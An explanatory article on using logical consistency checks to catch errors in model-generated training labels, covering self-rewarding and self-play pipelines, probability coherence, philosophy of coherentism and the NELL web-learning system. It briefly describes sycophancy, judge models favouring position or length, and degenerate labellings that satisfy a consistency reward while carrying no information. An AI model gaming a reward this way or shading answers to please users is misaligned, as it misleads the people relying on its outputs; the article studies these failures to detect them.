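# Can logical consistency checks catch errors in AI-generated training signals?

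## How models come to train on labels they made

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next word across a vast body of text. This makes a model fluent, and developers then train it further to favor some fluent answers over others. The model writes answers, a person or a program rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely, whether or not the ratings are correct. The rating is called the *training signal*, and it can be a label ("correct"), a score (4 out of 5) or a preference (answer A over answer B).

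A *gold label* is one that developers accept as correct because someone or something other than the model checked it, such as the label on an answer to a maths problem with a known solution. But models increasingly learn from *pseudo-labels*, which they or other models wrote. Training treats these labels as correct, although nobody has confirmed that they are.

A developer with a million pseudo-labels and no correct answers to compare them with can still check easily for labels that cannot all be true. Suppose a model marks "the bridge opened in 1932" as true and also marks "the same bridge opened in 1937" as true. At least one label is wrong, and the developer can tell without knowing when the bridge opened. As people write fewer of the labels, it matters more how many errors this kind of checking catches and which ones it misses.

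### Why developers replace human labels

The standard way to use human judgment in training is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the training signal. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) note in *Constitutional AI* that the method typically uses tens of thousands of human preference labels. As they also point out, the signal in the final step already comes from a model, so the move to model labels began within the human-feedback method.

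Lower cost further encouraged the use of model-made labels. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that a preference label cost $0.06 from a language model and $0.67 from a human, a ratio of about 11. The estimate is rough because the human figure is a per-word annotation price multiplied by 304 words and excludes the cost of training annotators. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives $1 or more for a human label and less than a cent for a model's, a ratio of more than 100.

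Another reason is the volume of training data. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts Alpaca, an early collection of example instructions and answers, on the order of 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and the later OpenThoughts 3 on the order of 10 billion. Nobody pays people to write that much. The individual items have grown too. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) observes that human evaluation gets more expensive as a model's written reasoning grows longer and its tasks take more steps.

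Spending more on human labels doesn't help when people cannot judge the task reliably. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) showed five annotators pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which the man had written. The annotators chose correctly about 60% of the time. A language model using labels it had generated itself reached about 80%, as high as with gold labels. On a task like this, human labels would hold the model back. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that a system needs superhuman feedback to exceed human ability.

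According to Lambert, model-written example answers have largely replaced human-written ones. The shift is less clear for preference labels. Academic experiments find that model preferences perform about as well as human ones, but the leading companies still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### Three pipelines

In *self-rewarding* training, a model scores its own answers. The process starts with a pretrained model, prompts and a small set of examples made with human input. For this set, Yuan and colleagues used 3,200 human-written instructions with answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. Each round produces preference pairs, each containing a prompt and the answers the model scored highest and lowest. The next version of the model trains on those pairs.

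*Constitutional* training gives written principles to a *judge model*, a language model that scores or compares outputs. Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, used roughly ten principles and had the model compare two candidate answers to each of a set of prompts that invite harmful replies. The model's choices produced preference data about harmlessness without any human labels for harm, though people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude that explains the reasons behind the values it sets out, instead of listing standalone principles as the old one did. Claude uses the document to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses.

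In *self-play*, a model sets tasks and then solves them. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a base model and a program that runs code, with no outside collection of problems, to produce coding tasks, their answers and a reward for each attempt. Other self-play systems have no program that can determine the correct answer. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual substitutes: a score from a judge model, or a *majority-vote label*, which is the answer the model gives most often when it tries the same question many times.

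Yang and colleagues sort such methods into five levels. At the first, a person labels every item. At the second, developers build human criteria into a reusable evaluator. At the third, rewards come from sources other than human judgment, and at the fourth, the system generates its own tasks. At the fifth, tasks, rewards and model all adapt to one another, and people control only the broad aims and an independent audit. Each higher level leaves people fewer chances to notice that a label is wrong.

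### Random and systematic error

A judge model that grades the same essay three times may give it 3, 4 and 3. This is *random error*, which varies from one sample or question to the next. Yuan and colleagues found this kind of variance in their model's scores, so they had it grade every answer three times and averaged the results.

A judge model that mistakes length for quality will overrate the same long essay each time it grades it. This is *systematic error*, which recurs in the same direction because the labeller holds a wrong belief or follows a wrong rule.

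A little algebra shows why averaging works on one and is useless against the other. Write the score on the *i*-th grading as

s<sub>i</sub> = q + b + e<sub>i</sub>

where q is the answer's true quality, b is the systematic error and e<sub>i</sub> is the random error of that grading, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². The mean of n gradings is q + b plus the mean of the random errors. If those errors are independent, so that one mistake does not make the next more likely, the variance of their mean is σ²/n. With σ = 1, a hundred gradings shrink the typical random error from 1 point to 0.1. The term b has no n in it. If the judge overrates long answers by half a point, a hundred gradings overrate them by half a point, and the close agreement among the gradings makes the result look trustworthy.

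Lambert describes human preference data as "high-noise and low-bias" and AI feedback as the reverse. People disagree with one another and with themselves, but many of their mistakes are random. A single model that labels everything makes fewer random mistakes but repeats its systematic ones. When the same model also writes the answers it judges, training can amplify those mistakes. Chu and colleagues warn that training a judge on pairs it ranked itself risks reinforcing its own biases, and Yang and colleagues warn similarly about any reward based on a model's confidence or on agreement among its answers.

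### Rules about which labels fit together

A *consistency constraint* is a rule about which combinations of labels can all be true. Labels are *consistent* if they satisfy every constraint being checked, but they can still be wrong.

*Mutual exclusion* is the constraint that two labels cannot both be true, though both can be false. A parcel cannot be in Leeds and Lisbon at the same time, but it may be in neither. Wen and colleagues apply this constraint to mathematics, where two different answers to one problem cannot both be correct.

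Checking a claim against its *negation* also catches the mistake of rejecting both, because exactly one of "the shop opens on Sundays" and "the shop does not open on Sundays" is true. The probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to exactly 1, whereas those of two mutually exclusive claims must add up to at most 1.

A *type constraint* requires the parts of a claim or program to be of the right kind. Only a person can be a chief executive, so a checker with Nagoya listed as a city rejects "the chief executive of Toyota is Nagoya." It also rejects a program that divides a street name by two. "The chief executive of Toyota is Lionel Messi" is false but passes, because Messi is a person.

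*Order constraints* apply to preferences. A labeller who prefers A to B cannot also prefer B to A, and one who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should, by *transitivity*, prefer tea to water. Order constraints can expose some systematic errors as well as random ones. If a judge model always favours the answer it reads first, its verdicts contradict each other when a developer swaps the two answers. When Yuan and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare their finished models, they guarded against this by running each comparison in both orders and recording a tie whenever the verdicts disagreed. Swapping would not catch a preference for longer answers, since the longer answer stays longer in either position.

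*Cross-question consistency* is the requirement that answers to logically related questions fit together. If a woman says that her brother was born in 1950 and later says that he turned twenty in 1980, at least one of those statements is wrong, though each sounds fine alone. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many language model failures are inconsistencies of this kind, which developers miss when they evaluate one answer at a time. Their example is sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to suit an opinion the user has revealed. To detect it, a developer has to ask the same question twice with different opinions attached.

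Pres and colleagues formalize the idea with a function φ that takes two questions and their answers. In its simplest form, φ returns 0 if the pair is consistent and −1 if it is not. Its appeal is that it doesn't use the gold label. But it does need a correct account of how the questions are related. For birth years, this is simple arithmetic, but for two loosely worded questions about medicine or law, another model may have to judge whether the answers conflict, which introduces that model's own errors.

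### Three uses of a constraint

The mildest use of consistency checks is to flag labels. A program finds combinations of labels that break a logical constraint, and the developer discards them or sends them to a person for review. At least one label in each combination must be wrong, but the check can't identify which, so discarding the whole combination may also remove correct labels. The model trains on the remaining labels as it would have without the check.

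A developer can also use a constraint to repair labels, as Wen and colleagues do in their Internal Coherence Maximization algorithm. Suppose the algorithm has marked two conflicting answers to a maths problem as true. Mutual exclusion allows only the first to be true, only the second, or neither. The algorithm scores each option, mainly by how well the model can predict each label from all the others in the set, and picks the best. The constraint narrows the options, but the choice among those left depends mainly on the model's own predictions. If those predictions are wrong, the repair can replace a visible contradiction with an error that no longer contradicts anything.

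The boldest use makes consistency the reward itself. In one version that Pres and colleagues describe, training maximises

L(θ) + λ · E[φ]

where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, L measures how well the model does against known data or rewards, E[φ] is the average consistency of its answers, and λ sets how much consistency counts. They keep L in the formula to prevent trivial solutions. Without it, a model can earn a perfect score for mutual exclusion by marking every claim false. This is a *degenerate labelling*: it scores well on the objective and carries no information. Rewarding agreement with a majority-vote label is a close relative of this use, since the model earns its reward by matching its own most common answer.

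Using a consistency check as a reward is riskier than using it to flag contradictions, because a reward changes the model. The reward from φ for removing a contradiction is the same whether the model corrects the wrong answer to match the right one or changes the right answer to match the wrong one.

There is evidence that labels can become less accurate even while the process that produces them runs normally. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports estimates for two self-play systems that train without gold answers. In R-Zero, which uses majority-vote labels, pseudo-label accuracy fell from 79% to 63% during training. In VisPlay, which works with images, it fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds as the question-writing part of the system grew stronger.

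Labels can be perfectly consistent and still often wrong. The five people guessing who wrote the blog posts never broke the order constraint that Wen and colleagues were checking, so a consistency check would have passed all their labels. But they were right on only 60% of the test pairs and 53.8% of the pairs meant for training, where tossing a coin would give 50%.

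## What passing or failing a consistency check proves

A failed check proves that at least one label is wrong. A pass doesn't prove that the labels are right, as the blog-post labels show, but it can be good evidence that they are, depending on how the labeller makes mistakes.

### What a violation proves

Suppose a model separately labels the four options of a multiple-choice question, A to D, as true or false, and exactly one option is correct. If it marks A and B true and C and D false, the contradiction doesn't show how many labels are wrong. Only one is wrong if the correct answer is A or B, but three are wrong if it is C, because A and B should be false and C should be true.

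A violation also sets a minimum on the number of errors. There must be at least as many wrong labels as the smallest number of label changes that would restore consistency, because the correct labelling breaks no constraint and so correcting every wrong label would restore it.

The table applies this to the four-option question. The percentages assume each label has a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others.

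| Options marked true | How often this happens | Fewest changes that restore consistency | Possible number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 49% | 0 | 0 or 2 |
| 2 | 33% | 1 | 1 or 3 |
| 3 | 8% | 2 | 2 or 4 |
| 4 | under 1% | 3 | 3 |

The minimum number of errors in each separate question can be added to give a minimum for the whole set. Counting broken constraints can overstate the number of errors, because one wrong label can break several constraints. For example, if a model misdates a treaty, that one error may contradict ten correct labels about what happened after it and produce ten violations.

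*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) develops this kind of counting into a general logic for classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. The logic determines which scores are possible given how often a classifier used each label. Suppose a classifier marks seven of ten statements true. If a developer knows that only four are true, they can conclude that the classifier made at least three mistakes, but not which labels are wrong. Without any knowledge of the answers, they can't rule out any score from zero to ten.

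A second classifier helps only where it disagrees with the first. If the two give different labels to four of the ten statements, they have made at least four mistakes in total, and one of them has made at least two. If they agree on all ten, both may be entirely right or entirely wrong. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) applies the same logic to judge models. In its running example, equations that treat each judge separately were enough to detect misalignment, and equations for pairs of judges can reveal more. The method allows for judges that tend to make the same mistakes, but each such correlation adds another unknown to the equations.

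### What a pass is worth

In the four-option example, the chance that all four labels are right is 0.8⁴, or 41%. But a set of labels passes whenever it marks exactly one option true, even if that option is wrong. This happens when the model marks the correct option false, which has probability 0.2, and marks exactly one of the three wrong options true, which has probability 3 × 0.2 × 0.8², or 0.384. The chance of both is about 8%. So 49% of label sets pass, and 84% of those are entirely right.

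That is a large improvement on 41%, and it required no gold labels. But the check discarded just over half of the sets, and 69% of the individual labels in those sets were right. The constraint also has to be strong enough. If the developer knows only that *at most* one option is correct, a set that marks every option false also passes. Then 59% of sets pass, and only 70% of those are entirely right.

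The 84% also depends on the error rate. If each label is wrong with probability e, the chance that a passing set is right is

1 / (1 + 3(e / (1 − e))²)

This comes to 99% when e is 0.05 and 43% when e is 0.4. At 0.5 it is 25%, the same as picking an option at random. A developer could estimate e from the share of sets that pass, which falls from 49% to 30% as e rises from 0.2 to 0.4, but only by assuming that the errors are independent.

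Suppose instead that the correct answer is A and a labeller always marks B true and the other options false. Its labels pass the check every time, even though those for A and B are always wrong. A developer who estimated the error rate from the pass rate would conclude that the labeller made no errors. Passing is evidence that labels are correct only to the extent that wrong labels would probably have failed.

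Real labellers make both random and systematic errors, and filtering increases the proportion that are systematic. Suppose a model labels 1,000 four-option questions. On 200 of them, it makes a systematic error, always marking the same wrong option true. On the other 800, it makes random errors at the 20% rate. After the developer discards every set that fails the check, about 589 questions remain, including all 200 with systematic errors, whose share has risen from 20% to 34%. The share of sets that are entirely right has also risen, from 33% to 56%, but most of the remaining errors are systematic.

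### Errors that contradict nothing

A model that mistakes Sydney for the capital of Australia marks "the capital is Sydney" true and the same claim about Canberra, Melbourne and Perth false. These labels satisfy mutual exclusion, because only one city is marked as the capital. They also satisfy the type constraint that a capital must be a city.

Now the developer asks where Australia's Parliament sits and adds the constraint that a parliament sits in its country's capital. The check catches the model's mistake about the capital only if the model correctly answers "Canberra," which contradicts its label for the capital. If it answers "Sydney," the labels pass again.

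A consistency check can detect a wrong label only if it conflicts with the model's other labels under a constraint the developer is checking. The conflict may involve more than two labels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives an example with three women: the first is taller than the second, the second is taller than the third, and the third is taller than the first. Any two of these claims can be true together, so a program that compares labels only in pairs would miss the contradiction.

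Finding the conflict doesn't settle how to resolve it. Moving the capital to Canberra takes one change, and so does moving Parliament to Sydney.

A violation proves that a label is wrong only if the constraint is true, and constraints can be false too. Suppose a developer assumes that a country's parliament always sits in its capital. The capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam, but its parliament sits in The Hague, so the check would flag two correct labels.

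Consistency checks are especially likely to miss systematic errors, because a wrong rule can also distort the related answers. Suppose a model applies the rule that a country's capital is always its largest city. It will name Sydney for Australia, Toronto for Canada and Istanbul for Turkey. If asked whether each country's capital is also its largest city, it will answer yes every time. More questions of this kind would only produce more agreement. To expose the rule, the developer needs a question that the model answers from other knowledge, such as where the country's parliament meets.

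### What repair guarantees for probabilities

Many models give probabilities instead of true-or-false verdicts, and making those probabilities consistent has a guaranteed benefit. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to claim A and 0.5 to its negation. The two should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2. Subtracting 0.1 from each gives 0.6 and 0.4, the nearest pair that adds up to 1.

The error for each probability is its squared distance from the truth, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

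| | Total squared error at 0.7 and 0.5 | Total squared error at 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| If A is true | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 |
| If A is false | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The repair lowers the total by 0.02 whether A is true or false, so the developer can be sure of the improvement without knowing which.

The statistician Bruno de Finetti first studied this effect, using squared error. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved a general version. They call a set of probabilities *coherent* if all of them could come from a single probability distribution. Any incoherent set can be replaced by a coherent one that has a lower total penalty however the facts turn out. A set that is already coherent has no such replacement. The theorem covers every continuous *proper* scoring rule, meaning one under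 which forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, describes an extension to rules that do not just add up a score for each claim, and relaxes the continuity requirement.

The proof is easiest to picture with squared error. Treat the model's probabilities as a point f, the nearest coherent probabilities as a point g, and the truth, written in ones and zeros, as a point v. Then

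‖v − f‖² ≥ ‖v − g‖² + ‖g − f‖²

where ‖v − f‖² is the squared distance between v and f. For a claim and its negation, the coherent points form a straight line, the shortest path from f to that line meets it at a right angle, and the formula is Pythagoras's theorem with an equals sign. The last term is the guaranteed improvement. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, state the guarantee for proper scoring rules in general: the repair improves the score by at least the measured incoherence. With ordinary squared error, a claim with probability a and a negation with probability b, the improvement is (a + b − 1)²/2. A gap of 0.2 gives 0.02, and a gap of 0.02 gives only 0.0002.

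The improvement can be larger than the minimum when the claims are related in other ways. In an example from Predd and colleagues, a forecast gives a probability of 0.95 to an event and 0.55 to a broader event that includes it, such as "it will snow" and "it will snow or rain." The narrower event cannot be more probable, and the nearest coherent forecast gives 0.75 to both. If it snows, this correction reduces the squared error from 0.205 to 0.125, and if it stays dry, from 1.205 to 1.125. Both reductions equal the guaranteed minimum of 0.08. If it only rains, the error falls from 1.105 to 0.625, a reduction of 0.48, which is six times the minimum.

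All of these gains come from removing the contradiction. In the first example, a squared error of 0.32 or 0.72 remains, and enforcing consistency can't reduce it further. A model that assigns 0.05 to a true claim and 0.95 to its negation is coherent but has a squared error of about 1.8, and the theorem provides no way to improve that forecast. It also doesn't help a developer choose between two coherent forecasts, because each has a lower squared error than the other under some possible outcome.

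The guarantee also does not apply to each probability separately. If A is true, lowering its probability from 0.7 to 0.6 makes that estimate worse, and the total improves only because the estimate for the negation improves more. If A is false, the estimate for the negation gets worse instead. A developer who trains only on the probability of A may therefore end up with a worse signal after the repair.

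A repair is no longer guaranteed to reduce error if it has to decide whether a claim or its negation is true. A model that marks both true has a squared error of 1. Changing one label to false lowers the error to 0 if the developer picks the right label and raises it to 2 otherwise. Setting both probabilities to 0.5 lowers the error to 0.5 in either case, but it leaves no verdict to train on.

### Whether coherence is a sign of truth

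Labels in a set may support one another as well as avoid contradiction, and philosophers have long debated whether this support is a sign of truth. They also call it *coherence*, but in a different sense from coherent probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three statements: John was at the scene of a robbery, he owns the type of gun the robber used, and he deposited a large sum the next day. No statement follows from the other two, but each becomes more likely if the others are true.

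A coherent account can still be fiction. Olsson (2002) remarks in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* that a well-composed novel may be far more coherent than reality. Two novels can also be equally coherent and contradict each other, so coherence alone cannot show which one to believe.

The philosopher Laurence BonJour tried to answer this objection in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985). He required a system of beliefs to treat a reasonable variety of its *spontaneous* beliefs as reliable. These are beliefs that simply occur to a person without any reasoning from other beliefs, such as the belief that there is a red book on the desk. Hauptli (2013) sets out the rest of the argument in *Lectures on Bonjour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 8*. Unlike a novel, such a system has to keep taking in new observations, which can easily upset its coherence. If it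 still stays coherent and stable for a long time, the best explanation is that its beliefs roughly match the world.

BonJour later abandoned this defence. In *Haack on Justification and Experience* (1997), he concedes that someone who relies on coherence alone must consult other beliefs in the same system to confirm that observations are coming in. A rival system can also contain beliefs about having made observations. Labels made by a model raise the same problem. If a model outputs a population figure and a statement that it checked the census, the statement is another output of the same model, so the developer still has to find out whether the model looked at the census.

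Independent witnesses provide a more promising case for coherence. In 1946, the philosopher C. I. Lewis considered "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story." Each report may deserve little trust, but the witnesses would be unlikely to tell the same false story by chance because there are so many they could tell.

Agreement between independent witnesses can be very strong evidence that they are right. Suppose a question has ten possible answers and two witnesses answer it independently. Each is right 70% of the time and otherwise equally likely to give any of the nine wrong answers, so each wrong answer has a probability of 0.3/9, or 1/30. Both witnesses are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and they give the same wrong answer with probability 9 × (1/30)² = 0.01. They therefore agree half the time, and when they agree, they are right 0.49/0.50 = 98% of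 the time.

If one witness copies the other, they always agree and are right 70% of the time, so the second report adds nothing. Lewis made the same point, dismissing as absurd the idea that unreliable reporters could serve the truth if they "fudged their stories into agreement." If the second witness copies only half the time and otherwise answers independently, agreement is right 79% of the time.

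Witnesses can also share mistakes without copying. Suppose the two answer independently, but every error lands on the same tempting wrong answer. They both give that answer with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so when they agree, they are right only 84% of the time. Two language models that learned from similar text may share mistakes in this way, so a developer has to measure how often their errors coincide. A single model that repeats a wrong answer because it learned something false is closer to the witness who copies.

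Lewis thought each witness needs some credibility to begin with, while BonJour held that enough agreement among independent witnesses could create credibility from nothing. Olsson proved that it cannot, extending an argument by the philosopher Michael Huemer. If a witness's report doesn't change the probability of a claim, the witness must be as likely to make that report when the claim is false as when it is true. If the witnesses are also independent, the same is true of their combined reports, so agreement doesn't change the probability either. In the ten-answer example, witnesses who pick at random are right 10% of the time, even when they agree.

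BonJour's defenders have questioned how the proof represents a worthless witness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roche takes BonJour to mean a witness whose report leaves the claim with a probability of one half. If there are ten suspects, each with a 10% chance of guilt before anyone testifies, such a witness is quite informative, because the report raises the named suspect's chance of guilt from 10% to 50%. If two such witnesses independently name the same suspect, and their errors are spread evenly among the other suspects, they are right 90% of the time. On this reading BonJour avoids the proof, but only because the witness has some credibility. Huemer later rejected the proof's definitions of independence and of a worthless witness. He showed that under different definitions agreement can raise the probability of a claim, but not that it must.

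Peter Klein and Ted Warfield gave another argument in 1994 that greater coherence does not make beliefs more likely to be true. In their example, a detective has strong evidence that a Mr. Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness reports seeing him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then learns that Dunnit has an identical twin. The detective's beliefs now fit together better, but there are more of them, and each added claim that isn't certain lowers the chance that they are all true.

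This argument leaves out the evidence for the new belief. Once the detective has found good evidence for the twin, the larger set can be more probable than the smaller set was before. Luc Bovens and Olsson showed in 2002 that this can happen. Trenton Merricks, in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, replied that the goal is to have true beliefs, and that the argument does not undermine coherence as a guide to that goal. The difference between having true beliefs and having no false ones matters for training data. If a hundred labels are each 99% likely to be right and their errors are independent, there is only a 37% chance that all of them are right, but a model can still learn well from them.

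Bovens and Hartmann reached a more damaging result in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*. They found that no ranking of stories by coherence alone always puts the more probable one first, even under the conditions most favourable to coherence, with independent and partly reliable witnesses. This is because which story is more probable can depend on how reliable the witnesses are.

Suppose three witnesses each make one claim about a burglary, and three others each make one claim about a fraud. Before they speak, each story has a 10% chance of being entirely true. The burglary story has a 20% chance of containing exactly one false claim and a 70% chance of being entirely false. The fraud story has a 90% chance of containing exactly two false claims. If witnesses are ten times as likely to make a claim when it is true as when it is false, their testimony raises the chance of being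 entirely true to 83% for the burglary story and 92% for the fraud story. If they are only twice as likely, the burglary story is the more probable one, at 35% against 31%. Any formula based only on what the witnesses claimed, and not on how reliable they are, will rank the stories the same way in both situations and be wrong in one of them.

Olsson later proved a similar result using just two witnesses who make the same claim. He had argued in 2002 that no measure of coherence could show how probable a story is without information about the reliability of its sources. Similarly, a pass on the four-option question means a 99% chance of being right at one error rate and 43% at another.

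Despite these results, coherence can still be a fallible guide to truth. In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the more coherent set of claims was usually the more probable one under almost all the measures philosophers have proposed. In *Why Coherence Matters*, Hartmann and Trpin (2023) propose a measure that tracks truth better than other measures, and argue that coherence is probably "our best available guide to truth" when more direct evidence is lacking. But they define coherence for information from independent and partly reliable sources, whereas the labels a model checks against one another all come from the same source.

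## Mutual exclusion and type constraints in NELL, a system that taught itself from the web

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University started the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL) in January 2010 to collect facts from web pages, and it was still running in July 2017. NELL used the facts it had accepted as examples for finding more, so nearly all its training labels were pseudo-labels. The researchers relied heavily on mutual exclusion and type constraints to keep errors out, which makes NELL an unusually long trial of both.

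### Semantic drift

NELL learns by *bootstrapping*. A person supplies a few examples of a category, such as Boston and Paris for cities. The program searches a large body of text for phrases that often appear next to those names, such as "mayor of," and then treats other names that follow "mayor of" as cities. It uses the new names to find new phrases, which it uses to find more names.

Nothing in this loop removes mistakes. If a peninsula gets into the list of countries, the system starts to treat phrases about peninsulas as signs of a country, and those phrases bring in more peninsulas. Researchers call this *semantic drift*. *Coupling Semi-Supervised Learning of Categories and Relations* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2009) describes the usual result as "internally consistent, but nevertheless incorrect."

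One remedy is to learn several categories at once and use the members of each as counterexamples for the others. If the program learns landforms as well as countries, a peninsula it has listed as a landform becomes a counterexample for countries. Ellen Riloff and Rosie Jones worked on this idea in 1999, and Roman Yangarber did in 2003. In 2007, James Curran, Tara Murphy and Bernhard Scholz proposed a version called *mutual exclusion bootstrapping*. Carlson and colleagues applied the idea to relations as well as categories, and added type constraints.

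### One learning cycle

The researchers' 2009 prototype learned 16 categories, such as city and athlete, and 14 relations, such as the one between a company and its chief executive. They first wrote an *ontology*, a list of the categories and relations and the constraints connecting them. They declared most categories mutually exclusive and specified the types of things each relation could connect. They also supplied 10 to 20 examples of each category and a similar number for each relation.

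In each cycle, the program uses the phrases it has accepted to extract new candidates from the text. If a faulty phrase produces the candidate "Boston is the chief executive of General Electric," the program drops that candidate unless at least two accepted phrases support it.

The candidate can be true only if Boston is a person. Under mutual exclusion, the program accepts a name as a person only if it appears at least three times as often with phrases that indicate people as with phrases that indicate a mutually exclusive category, such as cities. If Boston appears 5,000 times after "mayor of," it would have to appear at least 15,000 times with phrases that indicate people. So the program can reject Boston as a person even before it has listed Boston as a city.

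The type constraint then rejects the whole candidate, because a chief executive has to be a person.

The program scores the remaining candidates and promotes the best ones, up to 100 entries and five phrases for each category or relation. Promoted entries become training examples for the next cycle and counterexamples for every category that is mutually exclusive with their own. When the program promotes an entry for a relation, it also adds the two names in that entry to their categories.

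### Learning with and without the constraints

Carlson and colleagues ran three versions of the prototype for 15 cycles on 514 million sentences. The first used all the constraints. The second applied mutual exclusion only to the starting examples, so newly promoted entries no longer served as counterexamples. It also stopped copying new members of a narrow category, such as athletes, into a broader one, such as people. The third dropped the type constraints. A judge who did not know which version had produced each entry checked samples of 30 entries for each category and relation.

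The table gives the average *precision*, the percentage of accepted entries that were correct.

| | All constraints | Mutual exclusion for starting examples only | No type constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories, after 5 cycles | 92% | 84% | 89% |
| Categories, after 15 cycles | 83% | 63% | 79% |
| Relations, after 5 cycles | 92% | 88% | 57% |
| Relations, after 15 cycles | 84% | 66% | 42% |

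For categories and relations combined, the full version was 6 percentage points ahead of the version with limited mutual exclusion after five cycles and 20 points ahead after 15. We would expect the gap to widen like this if the constraints slow semantic drift. Every version kept some constraints, so the experiment doesn't show how badly the program would have drifted with none.

Precision differed greatly for some individual categories and relations. For the category of sports, precision after 15 cycles was 97% with all the constraints and 27% with limited mutual exclusion. For the relation between athletes and their teams, it was 100% with type constraints and 0% without them.

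Type constraints also reduced the number of entries, from an average of 458 per relation to 191. Multiplying these averages by the precision figures shows that, roughly, the constraints reduced the correct entries per relation from about 190 to 160 and the wrong ones from about 270 to 30. The program lost some correct facts but avoided almost nine-tenths of the errors.

A few categories had low precision even with every constraint in place: 50% for economic sectors, 40% for countries and 20% for hobbies. Versions with fewer constraints sometimes did slightly better. The full version accepted 1,637 names as countries, about eight times the number of actual countries, including "Bayfield Peninsula" and "Baltic Republics." None of the 16 categories covered regions or landforms, so these names had no mutually exclusive category to conflict with. The economic sectors category drifted into academic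 fields such as "Behavioral Science," which also had no category. The hobbies category drifted into a general list of plural nouns after the program accepted the phrase "the types of."

A developer can also build mutual exclusion into the training objective instead of using it as a filter. Carlson (2010), in *Coupled Semi-Supervised Learning*, trained classifiers with a penalty for placing the same phrase in two exclusive categories. These classifiers performed better than ones trained only on the labelled examples. Training still included the labelled examples, which discourages the trivial solution of placing no phrase in any category.

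### The long run

NELL extended the prototype to 123 categories and 55 relations. In *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010) report a 67-day run in which the system completed 66 cycles and accepted 242,453 entries.

NELL used four methods to find candidates. It matched phrases, as the prototype had, searched lists and tables on web pages, looked at the form of a name, such as its ending or capital letters, and inferred new relations from existing ones. NELL promoted a candidate if one method gave it a probability above 90% or if several methods proposed it, provided it broke no mutual-exclusion or type constraint.

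The researchers estimated precision by checking 100 entries from each third of the run. The last column of the table is the number of entries multiplied by the estimated error rate.

| Cycles | Entries accepted | Estimated precision | Approximate number of wrong entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | 9,000 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | 23,000 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | 33,000 |

Overall precision was 74%, so about 64,000 wrong entries passed the checks. Most of the checking had to come from mutual exclusion, because 95% of all entries only placed a name in a category, and type constraints in NELL apply to relations.

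Carlson and colleagues give two reasons for the decline. NELL extracted the easiest facts first, so later cycles needed more accurate methods to reach the same precision. It also trained on its own mistakes, which led to more mistakes. The figures don't show how much each contributed.

The decline varied widely. Samples of 25 from each third of the run contained no errors about which company a chief executive led or which team a coach worked for. For card games, precision in the samples fell from 40% to 20% and then to 0% in the final third, when NELL added 2,472 entries. Many came from casino spam, such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list." This phrase doesn't belong in any category, so adding more categories would not necessarily have produced a conflict.

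During the 67 days, people did little except approve or reject the inference rules that NELL proposed, which took a few minutes for each batch. They rejected, for example, a rule that would have labeled blogs in the media sector as New York newspapers. Moral Machines' *Machine Learning Project at Carnegie Mellon* (2010), a blog post that reproduces parts of a New York Times article, reports that after six months, about a quarter of the categories and relations were much less accurate than the rest. It adds that from June 2010, the researchers spent about five minutes on each one every two weeks, correcting blatant errors.

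The New York Times' *Aiming to Learn as We Do, a Machine Teaches Itself* (2010) reported that NELL had collected 390,000 facts by October, with an estimated accuracy of 87%. That is higher than the 74% from the 67-day run, but the researchers had no uncorrected copy of NELL for comparison, so the corrections may not explain the whole difference.

Later records give better evidence that human correction helped. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) reports 85,088 corrections over 58 months, or about 2.4 a month for each category and relation. Nearly a third of them came between cycles 100 and 166. The researchers later retrained NELL from its records at ten points in its history and checked its ten most confident new predictions for each of 31 categories and relations. Precision was relatively high at cycle 166 and lower from cycle 261 to cycle 731, and the researchers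 attribute the temporary improvement to the burst of feedback. They excluded every prediction that a person had already labelled, so the corrections seem to have improved NELL's accuracy on new cases too.

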